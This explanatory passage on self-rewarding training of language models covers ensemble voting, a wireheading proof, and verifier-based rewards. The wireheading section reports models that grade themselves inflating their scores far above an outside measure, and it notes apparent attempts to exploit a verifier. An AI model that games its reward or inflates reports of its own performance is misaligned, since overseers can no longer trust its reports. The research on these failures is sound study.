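But RLER's models all start from the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes. If both copies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, their average is also 60%, and the loop continues as it would with one model. If the second copy gives that answer only 30% of the time, the average falls to 45%, and a right answer with the remaining 55% scores higher.

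Tan and colleagues found that the copies became more different from one another during training. At the start, the ensemble's vote was 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy's vote. This advantage rose to 4.9 points, then fell to 2.1 by the end. The ensemble corrected some errors, but with such a modest advantage there is little reason to expect it to correct errors that are widely shared. A direct test would compare an ensemble of copies of one model with an ensemble of equally capable models from different families, and count how often the members of each give the same wrong answer.

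### When the model writes its own reward

A more direct shortcut appears when training also changes how the model grades. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) study *wireheading*, a form of reward tampering in which a system controls how its reward is measured instead of doing the task.

They prove that wireheading is the best policy if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that guarantees a reward of 1 is always available, and no honest action has an expected immediate reward above some limit c below 1. Always taking the guaranteed reward gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. An honest action gives at most c now and γ/(1 − γ) later, so it falls short by at least 1 − c. If c is 0.7, for example, taking a single honest action now lowers the expected total by at least 0.3.

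A model that writes both an answer and its own grade meets these conditions if its honest grades average below 1, because it can always write the top grade. The proof doesn't show how quickly training will produce a model that does this. It also doesn't rule out good answers, since a model that solves every problem and always gives itself a 1 gets the maximum reward.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded itself and received that grade as its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. A third used the outside measure without self-grading.

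When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while its score on ROUGE, an outside measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, was about 0.05. When only ROUGE determined the reward, the ROUGE score was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded the ROUGE score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so control over the reward explains only part of the inflation. Some of the rest may arise because a good summary can score low on ROUGE if its wording differs from the reference.

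The effect was much smaller for film reviews, with inflation of about 0.20 when grades determined the reward. Mistral still reached 0.75 accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades. These were small models trained for 500 rounds, so the results show that the shortcut is learnable, but not how often larger models would take it.

Zhou's audit shows a different mechanism. Zhou kept the original judge fixed, and it still accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the answers had changed.

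### When checking is easier than solving

Self-judging works better on tasks where the model can check an answer more reliably than it can find one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Finding the expression requires a search, but checking it takes only a short calculation.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, using the models' own verdicts as rewards. Both models became more accurate than when trained with a confidence reward. After about 200 updates, the verdicts became less accurate, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to exploit the verifier. The verdicts' accuracy later recovered while the true reward kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. It succeeded with both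 grading prompts they tried, whereas the base model succeeded with only one.

*JURY-RL* (2026) goes further by separating the vote from the reward. A majority vote among the model's answers selects a candidate, and an external formal proof checker, which needs no answer key, determines whether that candidate earns the reward. If the checker does not confirm the candidate, the method withholds the reward from the majority answers and distributes a substitute reward among the others, so a mistake is not rewarded just because it is common.
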